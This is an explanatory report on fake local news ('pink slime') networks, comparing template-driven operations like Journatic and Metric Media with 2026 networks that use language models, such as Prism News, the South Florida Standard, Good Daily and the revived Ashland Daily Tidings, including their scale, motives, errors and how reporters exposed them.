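# Fake local news sites before and after language models: scale, cost, detection and audience

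## What fake local news sites are and how they worked before language models

A fake local news site is a website that looks like a community newspaper but has no local newsroom and hides who runs it or why. Its title usually combines a place name with a word like "News" or "Times", often with a compass direction in front, as in the SW Oklahoma News and the NE Ohio Times. One American site was called North Boston News, although North Boston does not exist, according to What Works' *Priyanjana Bengani talks about ‘pink slime’ news sites and her research* (2023).

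Operators usually run more than one site. A group of sites that share an operator, templates, stories and servers is called a pink slime network, after the processed scrap meat that producers mixed into hamburgers. The largest American network had more than 1,200 sites by August 2020, over two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Simple scripts produced most of what those sites published, without a language model (an AI system trained on text that can write or rewrite articles on request). The record of these networks makes it possible to compare fake local news before and after language models, a comparison that arguments about the misuse of AI can rarely draw on.

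### Who runs them, and what for

The simplest motive is advertising revenue. The operator wants page views, and an article's content matters only insofar as it attracts them. Tow Center's *Pink Slime*, a long study from Columbia University's journalism school, excludes such ad farms from its definition, which covers only sites that exist to spread partisan material or polish reputations. That makes sense for a study of elections, but an assessment of what AI changes should include ad farms, because operators who live on small advertising payments have the most to gain from cheaper text.

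Sites used for paid political influence don't need to make a profit, because a campaign, a lobby or a company pays for coverage that readers will take for local reporting. The newspaper format may also have some legal value, since American election law has an exemption for the press. In *Distinguishing Journalism from Political Influence Operations*, Napoli and Royal (2025) argue for rethinking how the Federal Election Commission applies this exemption, because the line between journalism and political influence operations has blurred. A complaint to the commission accused one Illinois network of republishing campaign material in the format of community papers, but it was dismissed in July 2019.

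Foreign states have used the same format for propaganda. Researchers at Clemson University identified a network of local news sites that passed on Kremlin-backed stories in 2023, mostly aimed at weakening Western support for Ukraine.

The last motive is search rank. An operator can build up a site until Google ranks it high, then sell the web address, sell links from it, or publish flattering articles about clients who want favorable results when people search for their names. Some sites dating from 2015 and 2016 reached the first page of Google's results, just below official government and social media pages, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Hundreds of ‘pink slime’ local news outlets are distributing algorithmic stories* (2019). These motives overlap. Franklin Archer, a company in the same political network, also advertised public relations work, with testimonials from buyers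 of sponsored content.

### From Journatic to Metric Media

The best-documented American networks trace back to Brian Timpone, a former television reporter. In 2004 he was the publisher of the Madison County Record, a new print weekly in Illinois. The Washington Post reported that December that the US Chamber of Commerce had created the paper as part of its campaign against lawyers who sue businesses, without disclosing its role in print.

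Two years later Timpone founded Journatic, which sold real newspapers local items such as police blotters, house sales, school lunch menus and track results. By 2012 it had 60 full-time employees, 200 freelancers and more than 100 people abroad, according to WYSU's *Fake Bylines Reveal Hidden Costs Of Local News* (2012), an NPR report. Its clients included papers in the Tribune and Hearst chains. Ryan Smith, a Chicago freelancer who edited copy there for $10 an hour, took his concerns to the radio programme This American Life, which broadcast them in *Forgive us our Press Passes*. He also compared the product to pink slime in ground beef, which gave this kind of business its name.

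The deception included running items by writers in the Philippines under invented American names. One employee told Poynter (2012) that staff who phoned sources had to say they were calling for the client newspaper, and that some used temporary numbers with local area codes. While writing about a "Student of the Week" in Houston, Smith had to put off a school principal who invited him to drop by the next day. Poynter's *Cartoon* records that 32 items at the San Francisco Chronicle carried the byline "Jake Barnes", the name of the narrator of a Hemingway novel.

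Timpone said the aliases were needed because Google News would not list an item without a byline, and a handful of editors had assembled everything, so their real names would have appeared over and over. He added that people angry at seeing their house purchases published had threatened the staff with legal action. He said the aliases were used only on BlockShopper, Journatic's sister site for property news, and that workers abroad mostly gathered information. But one Filipino worker, asked on the programme whether he wrote the stories, said yes. Columbia Journalism Review (2012) quoted Timpone as admitting "we made a mistake".

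The Chicago Sun-Times and the GateHouse chain dropped Journatic's service, but its appeal to newspapers was clear. The Chicago Tribune had laid off 20 of the 40 people on its suburban team when Journatic took over their work, and a Tribune executive said output then tripled.

Journatic's customers were real newspapers with their own newsrooms, so it did not run fake local news sites under the strict definition. Related companies later published local news without such customers. Journatic became Locality Labs in 2013. In 2015 and 2016, a conservative political committee in Illinois paid another Timpone company, Newsinator, more than $300,000 for newspaper advertising on behalf of twenty candidates. A chain of Illinois titles followed under the name Local Government Information Services. Metric Media, which became the largest brand, appeared in 2019 under a business partner, Bradley Cameron.

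Priyanjana Bengani, a researcher at Columbia's Tow Center, used shared servers and tracking codes to find connections between these sites, starting from one that a Michigan newspaper, the Lansing State Journal, had exposed in October 2019. By December she had found at least 450 connected sites, of which 189 belonged to Metric Media and were less than a year old. Her second count, in Columbia Journalism Review's *As election looms, a network of mysterious ‘pink slime’ local news outlets* (2020), was more than 1,200. More than 700 of the local sites had gone live that year, before a presidential election, and Metric Media had titles in every state except Illinois, where the older chain already operated.

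### The paying clients

In October 2020 Davey Alba and Jack Nicas of The New York Times reported that conservative think tanks, political operatives, company executives and public relations firms were ordering and paying for the stories, according to Business Insider's *A network of 1,300 websites, newspapers trying to fill the void* (2020). Deadline Detroit reports that clients filed leads with the network and could specify what the story should cover, whom the reporter should call and what to ask. Some clients dictated edits afterwards. Most of the resulting articles weren't labelled as paid for, and they ran beside harmless local items that made them look respectable. Kennedy (2020), in *The king of ‘pink slime’ journalism is back, this time boosting Republicans*, gives the example of Jeanne Ives, a Republican candidate for Congress in Illinois, who had paid Timpone's companies $55,000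 over three years.

Ben Ashkar, an executive at a company that managed Metric Media's sites, denied the charge of pay-to-play, according to InfluenceWatch's *Metric Media*. His denial now looks doubtful. In Columbia Journalism Review's *The nonprofits and PACs that spent $14 million on the Metric Media* (2024), Bengani used campaign finance records and nonprofits' tax returns to trace more than $14 million in payments to the network's companies during 2021 and 2022. Groups backed by the shipping magnate Richard Uihlein paid $7.5 million of it.

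Nearly $5 million of that total came from the Metric Media Foundation, a nonprofit within the network, so direct payments from outside were nearer $9 million. Much of the money also paid for things other than articles, including robocalls, text messages, websites and mailed newspapers. Even so, the total shows that the clients had real budgets and could afford writers without automation.

Democrats have also used such sites, on a smaller scale. The Times compared Metric Media with Courier Newsroom, a progressive network, but found that corporate and political interests steered Metric Media's coverage more heavily. The Tow Center's study found that the vast majority of pink slime sites belong to the Metric Media family.

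### How a template makes an article

Template automation fills fixed sentences with figures from a database. One row of data is enough to show the steps. The county, towns and price below are invented, but the method is the one researchers inferred from the published articles.

1. A script downloads a table of fuel prices. One row reads: Tarrow County, regular, $3.09, week ending January 16.
2. An employee has already written a headline and a few sentences with gaps in them, such as "Gas in {town} averages {price} a gallon in week ending {date}".
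3. The script looks up which of the operator's sites cover towns in Tarrow County and fills the first gap with each town's name in turn.
4. It posts the results under a collective byline, for example "Metric Media News Service", and goes on to the next county.

| Site | Headline |
|---|---|
| Milbrook Times | Gas in Milbrook averages $3.09 a gallon in week ending January 16 |
| East Tarrow News | Gas in East Tarrow averages $3.09 a gallon in week ending January 16 |
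| Ferris Today | Gas in Ferris averages $3.09 a gallon in week ending January 16 |

One row has become three local stories, and a thousand rows would take the operator hardly any more effort than one. Government agencies supply most of the data for free, including school enrolment, campaign donations, census figures and professional licences. Fuel prices came from GasBuddy, a company that tracks filling stations. If a story needed no local figure, the operator could post it everywhere. Bengani found a single automated story on more than 850 web addresses, with different stock photographs.

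The method breaks when the data differ from what the template's author expected. One template was written to show that grants to election offices from a nonprofit funded by Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, had helped Democrats in 2020. In Jasper County, South Carolina, the Democratic share had fallen, so the template produced a headline announcing that Democratic support "rises -3%". The article also reported that Republican turnout had grown by "only 36.5%", compared with 20.6% for the Democrats. Any editor would have caught these errors, so presumably none read the article.

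### What Metric Media published in 78 days

Royal and Napoli's *Local Journalism without Journalists* (2022) is the most careful measurement of a template network. Their program visited 999 sites, 965 of them Metric Media's and 34 from the related Illinois chain, every day from November 16, 2020 to February 1, 2021. It recorded about 217,000 unique articles, 97% of which Royal and Napoli judged to be automated.

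Royal and Napoli inferred the 97% figure because they could not observe how the articles were produced. They counted an article as automated if its byline was the in-house news service or the name of the site. They then wrote about 200 search patterns to sort these articles into families with the same headline structure, and checked whether the articles in each family matched. For each family, they took a sample, removed proper nouns and very common words, and compared every article with one chosen at random. The score was the number of distinct words the two articles shared, divided by the number of distinct words across both, so identical vocabularies score 1 and wholly different ones score 0. The average family scored 0.92. Royal and Napoli acknowledge that a person could conceivably have typed the roughly 20,000 near-identical reports on fuel prices, but the 97% figure seems sound. It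 includes about 2,500 press releases written by people outside Metric Media.

Metric Media claimed more than five million articles a month. The study's total averages roughly 84,000 a month, about a sixtieth of that. Some of the gap must come from counting a story once for each site that carried it, and some from articles that never appeared on the front pages or news feeds the study's program checked. There is also reason to doubt large, round figures from the operators.

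Most of the automated articles served to make an empty site look busy, and hardly anyone was meant to read them. Nearly 7,000 were about the expiry of people's professional licences. Only 1.31% of the automated articles ever appeared in the part of a front page visible without scrolling, and only one of the links that human authors put in their own stories led to an automated article.

Template automation could also carry a political message if the message could be expressed as data in a table. Two sets of stories, one about tax rates under Joe Biden's plans and one grading state governors on a conservative think tank's scale, made up 0.43% of the automated articles but 64% of all front-page appearances by automated articles. Two weeks after the 2020 election, the Georgia sites ran 143 templated stories, county by county, suggesting that officials were rejecting suspiciously few absentee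 ballots, a claim Donald Trump was also making.

People wrote the remaining stories, about 4,200 under 161 names. The median author published one story, but among authors with at least five, the median had published in 30 localities. Nearly two-thirds of the sites never published a human-written article of their own. They borrowed from one "hub" site per state, such as Georgia's Peach Tree Times, and the hubs covered state and national politics almost exclusively.

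Royal and Napoli read the human-written stories from the three states with the closest presidential results and compared them with stories from a random group of other states. The contested period ran from election day to January 8, 2021, the day after Congress finished certifying the result.

| State | Share of human-written stories about election fraud, contested period | Stories per day, contested period | Stories per day, afterwards |
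|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 78% | 2.41 | 0.13 |
| Arizona | 76% | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Wisconsin | 71% | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| Median of comparison states | 16% | 0.69 | 0.29 |

These numbers are small, with Georgia's 78% representing 102 of 130 stories. Any newsroom would also produce some of this pattern, since a disputed count is news in the state where it happens. It is harder to explain the collapse afterwards that way, when Georgia's sites published only three human-written stories in three and a half weeks. It looks as if the network paid for writers while the dispute lasted and then stopped, which fits an influence campaign better than a newspaper.

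### The room that closing newspapers left

Fake local news sites would not have got far in towns with healthy newspapers. The internet took much of newspapers' advertising and subscription income, and more than 3,200 papers have disappeared in the United States since 2005, according to a 2024 Northwestern University count that *Confronting the Future of Local News* cites. Newspapers employed 75,000 journalists in 2005 and just under 30,000 in 2023. More than 1,000 counties lack even one full-time local journalist, according to an index that Digital Content Next describes. A new site in such a place has little competition in searches for the town's name, and no local reporter is there to ask who owns it. It also benefits from Americans' greater trust in local news than in other journalism. Meanwhile, understaffed surviving papers had accustomed readers to thin, centrally produced articles,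 some of them from Journatic.

The decline of local news explains why there was room for these sites better than it explains where operators put them. Metric Media spread its sites roughly by population, with extra ones in North Carolina, Ohio and Pennsylvania, all potential swing states in 2020. It does not seem to have chosen places by their need for news. In Mount Vernon, Ohio, the company took over an 80-year-old independent newspaper. When a water main burst there in October 2020 and the city told residents to boil their water, the paper did not cover it for several days, and city leaders sent out text messages instead.

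### What a language model adds, and how to tell whether it matters

Templates need data in a table. No agency publishes a table of what a school board argued about, so a template network has to pay a person to write that story or go without it. The main technical difference is that a language model can start from any text. It can take an article from a real newspaper and restate the same facts in other words. It can vary its prose, so that a thousand articles on one subject no longer score 0.92 for similarity to each other and a search pattern for headlines catches few of them. It can also invent reporters with names, biographies and a consistent style, whereas the template networks mostly used a "news service" byline.

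All of that is a large gain over templates but a much smaller one over Journatic, which was already using invented reporters by 2012. Rewriting was also routine. Two years before ChatGPT, Bengani found Catholic-themed sites in the Timpone network that reworked articles from diocesan newspapers. Paying people to write also produced varied prose. The media scholar Nicole Cohen, quoted in the Tow Center's study, places distant freelancers and "robot reporters" in a history of cost-cutting that goes back to when reporters began phoning in facts for someone else to write up.

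The fact that AI can now do something is little evidence that the harm is new, so the comparison needs a stricter test. A harm is new if nobody could have caused it before at a realistic price, and cheapened if only its price or volume has changed. A realistic price is one that somebody with a motive would actually have paid. That limit is fairly high, because the political clients paid millions of dollars over two years. Anything they could have bought from human writers counts as cheapened, even if an advertising operator with a tiny budget can do it today for the first time.

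The test is deliberately strict about what counts as a new harm. Making an existing harm cheaper can still do damage, because a hundred times as many sites could have effects that a few did not. One clear case without a precedent would establish a new harm, but showing that language models made an existing one cheaper requires prices and counts from before and after they arrived.

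## What reporters found inside networks that use language models

Since 2024, journalists have traced several networks that use language models and described how the networks operate. Before language models, Journatic needed hundreds of people to supply local items to existing newspapers, while in 2026 Prism News ran more than 200 publications of its own with four employees.

That comparison is rough because Metric Media's scripts had already replaced most writers by 2020. But the newer operators have also automated stories that a person would previously have had to rewrite, such as a dispute over a county prosecutor or a profile of a chicken farmer.

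### Prism News

Prism Media, a start-up in Tel Aviv, launched Prism News in May 2026 and suspended it in August. The company planned to create hundreds of titles, automate them and sell advertising. None of its four employees appears to have worked in journalism. The chief executive, Dekel Valtzer, had founded an e-commerce company. The lead investor was the venture fund Flex Capital, according to *I Try to Assume Stupidity Instead of Malice* (2026), part of a two-part investigation by the newsletter Spin Class.

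Maxwell Howard, a reporter in northern Michigan, looked into the company after a site for Grand Traverse County appeared there in the spring. He reported in Interlochen Public Radio's *Michigan’s newest newsrooms are AI machines built on others’ reporting* (2026) that the site published two to six local stories a day under the names of nearly 40 invented journalists. Spin Class' *The Tiny Israeli Start-Up Behind Hundreds of AI Pink Slime News Sites* (2026) gives about the same number of invented journalists for the whole network, with beats ranging from local politics to jewelry, so the sites seem to have shared the same bylines.

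Many of Prism Media's publications weren't local news. Its launch announcement described titles for sourdough bakers and KPMG employees alongside one for residents of Onondaga County, New York. Prism said it covered 84 counties, according to Straight Arrow News' *When AI reports the news, facts don’t always get in the way*. If each county had one title, local news made up about two-fifths of the catalogue, and headlines that reported 200 local news sites gave more than twice the true number. Most of the other titles were for hobbies, and about 20 were for staff of large companies. KPMG told Spin Class that it had no commercial relationship with Prism and had not known about its title.

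Daniel Koren, who handled partnerships for Prism, denied that the system copied articles. He told Spin Class that it used licensed AI search tools to collect facts from several independent sources, then wrote an article from scratch. The examples that journalists checked don't fit this description well. Prism's story about Jonah Ezell, a young chicken farmer, summarized one by UpNorthLive, a local news outlet, and nobody from Prism had spoken to him. Allan Leibowitz, who runs digitalDrummer, a site about electronic percussion, found that Prism had published counterparts to eight of the ten stories he published between June 10 and July 15, 2026, including some based on his own interviews and equipment tests. He had discovered Prism when Koren emailed him one of the rewrites and suggested he share it with his readers.

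Koren may have been right that the sentences were new, but a language model can reword every sentence of a story and still take all the facts from one reporter.

The rewriting introduced errors. One article put Traverse City in southwest Michigan, when it is in the northwest. Another gave the wrong reason for a recall petition against the county's prosecutor. The AI-generated illustrations were worse, with some changing the race of real people and one showing sheriff's deputies rescuing a group in a life raft during a flood, which never happened. Ezell told Howard that the picture of him "almost passes," but it showed him on a hillside at sunset, overlooking chicken structures unlike any on his farm.

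The errors caused some alarm in Gallup, New Mexico, where the main newspaper, the Gallup Independent, had closed in February 2026. During severe flooding that summer, Prism's site for the county published a story about a woman who had drowned, and residents believed that the current floods had killed her. Matt Robinson, the city's tourism and marketing manager, told the news outlet Source NM that she had died the year before. On July 18 the site ran a story about a March 2020 robbery at a Walmart in which two women were beaten. The article eventually gave the date, but it still drew about 250 shares and dozens of comments, mostly about security at the store, and the police put out a notice advising residents to use verified sources.

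Zachary Metzger, who directs Northwestern University's research on the state of local news, told Straight Arrow News that he expects the system to mistake old stories for current ones wherever few outlets publish, because it has little recent material to draw on. If he is right, Prism's method worked worst in the places the company said it wanted to serve. These errors are also harder to spot than template errors such as Metric Media's headline about support that "rises -3%", because a well-written story about an old drowning looks much like a story about a new one.

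Prism later published an article headlined "Gallup officials warn AI news is spreading flood misinformation", without mentioning that the officials were talking about Prism. Presumably no employee had read the article. The company acknowledged on its disclosure page that nobody edited individual articles by hand before they went out, though it said that people supervised each publication as a whole.

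That page makes it debatable whether Prism ran fake local news sites in the strict sense, which requires concealment. Prism announced itself in a press release and put a small "AI" badge beside each invented byline, linked to the disclosure page. But Spin Class found no such notice on Prism's social media accounts, where many readers of local news would first see a story. Prism also gave its personas more elaborate identities than an openly automated service needed. "Dr. Elena Rodriguez", a persona with a PhD, wrote about a measles outbreak among farm workers in Arizona and listed the symptoms to watch for. Prism did not explain why it gave her a doctorate.

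The sites went down "for maintenance" on August 13, as Spin Class was finishing its second article. By August 17 they showed only a notice that Prism had completed its "initial experiment". *Prism News shuts down network* (Howard, 2026) reports that the company had also cleared months of posts from its Facebook pages. Prism gave no reason for the shutdown, and bad publicity may not have been the main reason. Koren had already told Spin Class that most of the sites got very little traffic and that many had virtually no readers, because Google had not yet indexed them.

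### The South Florida Standard

In early 2026 the South Florida Standard was publishing three stories a day, including weekends, under a fictitious editor-in-chief and staff. The editor, Sofia Delgado, was supposedly a bilingual mother of two from Hialeah. The Florida Trib's *The rise and fall of an AI-driven ‘local news outlet’* (2026), an investigation with the podcast Question Everything, traced the articles to real news outlets, mainly Florida Politics. The operator had run those outlets' stories through AI and republished them.

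The Florida Trib asked Casey Frechette, a journalism professor with long experience in web development, to examine the Standard's code. He found the same source code behind the Charleston Sentinel in South Carolina and the San Francisco Download in California. The code also contained links to The Discoverability Company, a Philadelphia business that helps clients push unwelcome results down in Google searches. Its founder, Drew Chapin, who had pleaded guilty in 2021 to defrauding investors, then acknowledged that the Standard was his. He said he had set up 17 such sites, which together had more than 3,500 pages and about 44,000 visitors.

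At least nine of the "reporters" on the three sites shared a name with someone accused or convicted of fraud or conspiracy. The site's administrators had said that AI generated the names at random and that any match with real people was coincidental. That is hard to believe, because at times in 2023 every reporter on the San Francisco Download's homepage had the name of a person convicted of fraud, and Chapin's own name was among them. One car writer shared a name with someone convicted of selling nonexistent Ferraris. Some of the reporters also had personal websites that described them as journalists at Chapin's outlets and contained markers linking them to his company.

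The most likely purpose was to make searches for these names turn up a journalist before a conviction. Chapin had recommended the general method, burying old search results under new material, in a webinar for people with white-collar convictions. He would not say whether any of the people named were clients, and he described the Standard as a six-month experiment in how search engines rank pages. The administrators had earlier said the purpose was to build up the site's standing with search engines and sell it to an investor in web addresses.

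Inventing reporters to crowd out search results for a real person is new among the documented networks. Journatic also invented reporters, but not for this purpose. The tactic didn't depend on a language model, since a reputation firm with paying clients could have hired someone to write a short biography and a dozen articles for each name. Language models have reduced the effort involved. Chapin showed a reporter how an AI assistant could produce a complete local news site, with a mission statement, staff and articles, in 15 minutes from a short prompt and a $10 web address.

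By his own account the experiment did not work very well, because search engines could tell his sites from The New York Times.

### Good Daily

Matthew Henderson, a software engineer and start-up founder in New York City, built a network of daily email newsletters for 355 American towns and cities. The newsletters had names like Good Day Fort Collins and Daily Bentonville. Andrew Deck of Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, exposed the network in January 2025, and KUNC's *Two Colorado cities are targets of AI-generated newsletters from NYC* (2025) quotes his findings at length. Henderson's software looked for local stories online, picked some, summarized them, edited and approved its own summaries, and emailed them. Each item linked to the original story. Readers were not told that language models chose and wrote the items, or that hundreds of other towns had the same newsletter.

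An outside count of Good Daily's newsletters came unusually close to the operator's own figure. *The nearly full list of Good Daily's AI-generated local newsletters* (Deck, 2025) lists 337 editions in 47 states, while Henderson, the operator, confirmed 355.

Most of the fakery was in the material around the articles, such as testimonials and engagement counts, and none of it required AI. All the newsletters carried the same seven testimonials. The Limestone Post, a magazine in Bloomington, Indiana, found that they placed a satisfied reader called "Randy K." in its own city, in Terre Haute, and in Bloomington, Illinois. Henderson denied inventing the endorsements and called them "sanitized amalgamations" of real ones, according to Hanson in *Return to “Pink Slime” Journalism*. The magazine also found a routine item about street safety credited with more than 4,000 likes and 833 comments, although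 the newsletter claimed only 1,500 subscribers in the city and its website had no way to like or comment.

Some of those subscribers had not chosen to subscribe. Everyone Deck interviewed about it said the newsletter had simply started arriving. Deck told Blum in *Reporter exposes network of AI-generated ‘local’ newsletters* that Henderson suggested relatives or hackers might have signed people up, but could not support either explanation. Deck could not prove how it happened. The Limestone Post found some of its own contributors' rarely used work addresses on the lists, which makes it less plausible that relatives signed people up.

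Henderson's income came from advertisements and reader donations. In about half of his markets, he also promised 10% of advertising profits to a local nonprofit chosen by reader vote. This helped his marketing, since charities urged their supporters to subscribe. A children's speech and reading center in Fort Collins won for 2024, but its director learned this only from Deck. When she asked about the prize, she was told that the company had had a rough year. Henderson told Deck that winners in unprofitable markets would get help such as advertising credits instead.

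Some readers still liked the product. One Fort Collins resident wrote on Reddit that it was the only local news they got. The Limestone Post listed its objections to Today in Bloomington but conceded that it did a good job as a front page for a city whose news was scattered across seven outlets.

After Deck's investigation, at least one advertiser withdrew. But 6AM City, a local newsletter company, later bought Good Daily and made Henderson its vice president of engineering. *How a local newsletter company is leveraging AI* (Owens, 2025) reports that by December 2025 6AM City was in more than 400 markets and could launch AI newsletters in towns of 20,000 people for "pennies a day". Patch, another local news company, offers AI newsletters under its own name, and they have nearly a million subscribers in 14,000 communities (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026). So there is demand for automated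 local summaries even when the publisher is open about where they come from. Good Daily's concealment may have made its newsletters look more local, but the business did not obviously depend on concealment.

### The Ashland Daily Tidings

The Ashland Daily Tidings, an Oregon newspaper founded in 1876, closed in January 2023. Its web address became inactive, and soon afterwards a site with the paper's name appeared there. This is a revived newspaper title, the name or web address of a closed newspaper that an unrelated operator has taken over. The operator gets a name that local people already trust, while a new site would need years to earn that trust.

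Haas (2024), in *AI slop is already invading Oregon’s local journalism*, tried to find all eight contributors listed on the site. One was Joe Minihane, a real journalist who lives in Britain. Ten stories published under his name in his supposed first month would have required more than 1,200 miles of travel, including skiing on Mount Ashland and eating at 15 restaurants in Roseburg. Minihane had been to Oregon once, on holiday in Portland. The site also used the names of two London correspondents for the Daily Mail and two people who had worked as journalists in southern Oregon. Three journalists told Haas they had no idea that their names or pictures were on the site.

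The articles had new headlines and slightly altered sentences, but their facts and quotations came from other outlets, including Ashland.news and Haas's employer, Oregon Public Broadcasting. Haas attributes the articles to AI but doesn't explain how he determined this. He is probably right, given the number of articles and when they appeared, but the evidence is weaker than for Prism or Good Daily, whose operators described their systems.

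Haas never identified the operator. According to the site, Difference Media, a Texas company that promotes Christian music, had bought it in 2021, but an official at the company had not heard of the paper. Steve Saslow, who had owned the real Tidings, said his lawyers thought the people responsible were abroad, probably in China, and that finding them would be like "pursuing a phantom". He decided not to spend money on the search.

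Advertising was almost certainly the motive. The site carried banners and pop-up videos from Google and other advertising companies. Google removed its ads from certain pages after Haas contacted the company, but they were still on the homepage on December 2, 2024. Meanwhile, more than half the names had disappeared from the staff list, and other names had replaced them on old stories. *The case of the zombie newspaper in Southern Oregon* (Chávez and Haas, 2025) reported in January 2025 that whoever was filling the site with AI-generated content still controlled its web address.

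### Harm to reporters and the people they write about

The newsrooms that do the original reporting suffer the most direct harm. Bert Etling, the former editor of the Tidings, now runs Ashland.news. He learned about the revived Tidings site because his reporters recognized their own stories on it. The site was competing with him under his former paper's name. Peter Schorsch, the publisher of Florida Politics, said AI bots sometimes copy so many pages at once that they overwhelm his website and readers can't reach it.

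Copying can also distort the original. Leibowitz has measured the delay in electronic drum equipment for more than a decade. Prism used an outdated version of his results to name the fastest and slowest models, and it added conclusions he had not drawn.

It is less clear how much money the newsrooms lose, and nobody in these cases could put a figure on it. Henderson argued that his newsletters helped local publishers by sending them readers. Rodney Gibbs of the National Trust for Local News, which owns more than 60 newspapers, bluntly rejected this. The Limestone Post asked two Bloomington publishers, and neither had noticed any change in traffic, though Good Daily's links left out the identifier that would have let them measure it. In Athens Independent's *Don’t fall for the AI-generated newsletter scam*, the editor of an Ohio news site accepted that short summaries with links broke no copyright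 law and would have welcomed a service that only referred readers. The editor reasonably objected to Good Daily's purpose, since it could sell advertising to the same local businesses.

In March 2024, before Haas called him, someone had also taken over Minihane's lapsed personal website, filled it with praise for his writing and added links to a service that sold essays to students. Journalists depend on their bylines to find work, and two apparently unrelated sites were using his to make money. This went further than Journatic's aliases, but it was ordinary identity theft that anyone could have committed with a photograph and a text editor.

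In the worst incident, Prism rewrote an Interlochen Public Radio interview with a parent whose teenager was attacked at a residential facility, and included the teenager's real name, which the station had withheld. Prism removed the name when the station complained, but would not tell Spin Class where it had come from. Howard guessed that the system had matched the story to other public sources, perhaps local government records. David Hoppe, a media and technology lawyer, told Spin Class that publishing the name could support claims for negligence and for public disclosure of private facts.

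Of these cases, this incident comes closest to a new kind of harm. A template could not have caused it, and a paid rewriter would normally have left the victim's name out because it wasn't in the article. If Howard's guess is correct, software identified a victim without anyone asking it to. A malicious or careless person could have done the same search by hand in an afternoon, so the harm itself was already possible. The difference is that nobody at Prism needed to want the name published, or even to know that it had been withheld.

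### Partisan sites in the 2026 midterms

The operators who copied local reporting were mostly after money, but political clients also continued to fund sites. The news agency AFP reported on these politically funded sites before the American midterm elections of November 2026, in a story published in Finnish as Demokraatti's *Poliittiset mainossivustot hämäävät USA-välivaalien äänestäjiä* (2026). NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, had identified about twenty new pink slime publications that year, bringing the total to nearly 1,200. Researchers told AFP that some of the operators used AI to produce content, but the report does not identify those operators or specify how much of their content was produced with AI.

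Two networks, One Nation on the Republican side and the American Independent on the Democratic side, had spent more than $800,000 by the end of August to promote their articles on Facebook and Instagram. Partisan operators were already paying for such promotion before language models were in common use. Fortune (2022) reported NewsGuard's estimate that pink slime sites had spent about $3.94 million on the same platforms in 2022, up to late October. The American Independent spent only $132,500 of that, according to NewsGuard's *Misinformation Monitor* (2022), while a newer outlet called the Main Street Sentinel spent $1.2 million.

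These totals don't show that spending fell, because the 2026 figure covers only two networks and stops two months before the vote, and in 2022 spending rose markedly in the final weeks. But they suggest that AI matters less to this kind of operator. Partisan networks pay heavily to put articles in front of voters, and cheaper text doesn't reduce that cost.

In *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) reported in late October on sites of unknown origin that ChatGPT was using in its answers.

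A commercial site can also turn political. Kevin DeLuca, a political scientist at Yale who studies pink slime, thought the South Florida Standard had "obvious political uses", because its operator could take a campaign's money and place an article whenever the campaign needed one. There is no evidence that Chapin did so. Prism's spokesman told Spin Class that no government or political organization had ever approached the company about distributing content.

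### Common features, and how reporters found the operators

| | Prism News | South Florida Standard | Good Daily | Ashland Daily Tidings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Start-up in Tel Aviv | Reputation business in Philadelphia | Software engineer in New York | Unknown |
| Known staff | 4 | Founder; others unknown | 1 | Unknown |
| Size | 200+ publications, 84 counties | 17 sites | 355 newsletters | 1 known site |
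| Source of text | Rewritten reporting and web sources | Rewritten reporting | Summaries with links | Rewritten reporting |
| Names used | Invented, with an AI badge | Invented staff; some names match people convicted of fraud | Founder's own; doubtful testimonials | Partly those of real journalists |
| Main motive | Advertising | Search rank | Advertising and donations | Advertising |
| After exposure | Suspended | Offline | Sold to a larger company | Still online a month later |

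All four networks depended on journalism that others had paid for. Such networks need a working newsroom nearby to copy, and their output gets worse without one. Only the Tidings is known to have stolen the names of working journalists. Where the operator is known, the staff was tiny, although that may be partly because small operators are worse at hiding.

These operators made careless mistakes. Henderson pasted identical testimonials into every newsletter, so a web search for one sentence brought up all 355. Domain records led Deck only to a blank website, but he gave one newsletter $5 and traced the charge to Henderson's company. Chapin left links to his own firm in his sites' code. The Tidings listed real people whom a reporter could call, and Prism emailed a journalist his own work. A language model could have written different testimonials for each town in minutes, and reporters are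 less likely to have found operators who did this.

Location also affects which sites reporters find. Etling's staff could recognize their stories in the Tidings because Ashland still had reporters. Bloomington had seven news outlets, and Traverse City has a public radio station with time to investigate. In a county with no journalists, nobody would be there to notice copying or write about it. Press reports therefore probably miss many sites in the places where readers have the fewest alternatives, along with any that invent stories rather than copying them. They also can't show how common each type of operator is, so finding three advertising businesses and one reputation firm doesn't mean that three-quarters of all such sites run on advertising.

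Reports about these networks need checking, because some of them come from AI newsrooms. *A right-wing media chain tried to replace 47 newspapers with AI*, a newsletter article about the collapse of a chain that had supposedly dismissed its journalists, now opens with an apology because its writer relied on The Editorial, an outlet that itself appears to be entirely AI-generated. Some of the newspapers that the article said had closed still seem to be publishing.

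## How many sites there are and how far the counts can be trusted

Press investigations can't supply a total, but several groups have tried to count fake local news sites or similar sites. Their totals range from about 1,200 to more than 15,000, mostly because their definitions differ.

### Output before and just after ChatGPT

*NELA-PS* (Horne and Gruppi, 2024) is the fullest record of what template networks published. It contains 7,910,965 articles from 1,093 sites, collected from March 1, 2021 to January 4, 2024, which was 13 months after the release of ChatGPT. Horne and Gruppi took 1,203 web addresses from Bengani's lists of the Timpone networks and dropped 110 that had no working feed (a machine-readable list of a site's latest articles). A program then read every feed twice a day and saved any new articles. Horne and Gruppi are confident that it caught nearly everything the sites produced.

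The total is about 7,600 articles a day, or seven per site. The only rate available for Prism News is Howard's, of two to six local stories a day on one county site in Michigan. If all 200 of Prism's titles published at that rate, the network produced between 400 and 1,200 articles a day. That is at most a sixth of the template networks' average, and fewer per title. On this estimate, Prism alarmed people in Gallup without outproducing Metric Media. The assumption that all its titles published at the same rate could easily be wrong, because nobody has measured the output of its hobby and company titles.

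The template articles averaged 134 words, against 517 in a matching set of 2,193,331 articles that real local outlets published from May 2021 to December 2023. The original version of that set covered 313 outlets, and if the later one covered the same outlets, each published about seven articles a day, the same as a pink slime site. So the template networks got their volume from having so many sites. The template sites also published nearly equal numbers of articles, whereas real outlets differ widely in how much they publish.

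The average of seven articles a day per site conceals wide variation. Between May 2021 and May 2023, the network's daily output ranged from about 1,000 articles to 30,000. For almost all of 2023 it stayed between 1,000 and 5,000, or roughly one to five per site, which is close to the rate Prism assumed. Horne and Gruppi attribute the swings to the operators and rule out missing data. The largest American network therefore did not publish more in response to ChatGPT, at least in the first year after its release. Output may have been low simply because there was no national election in 2023.

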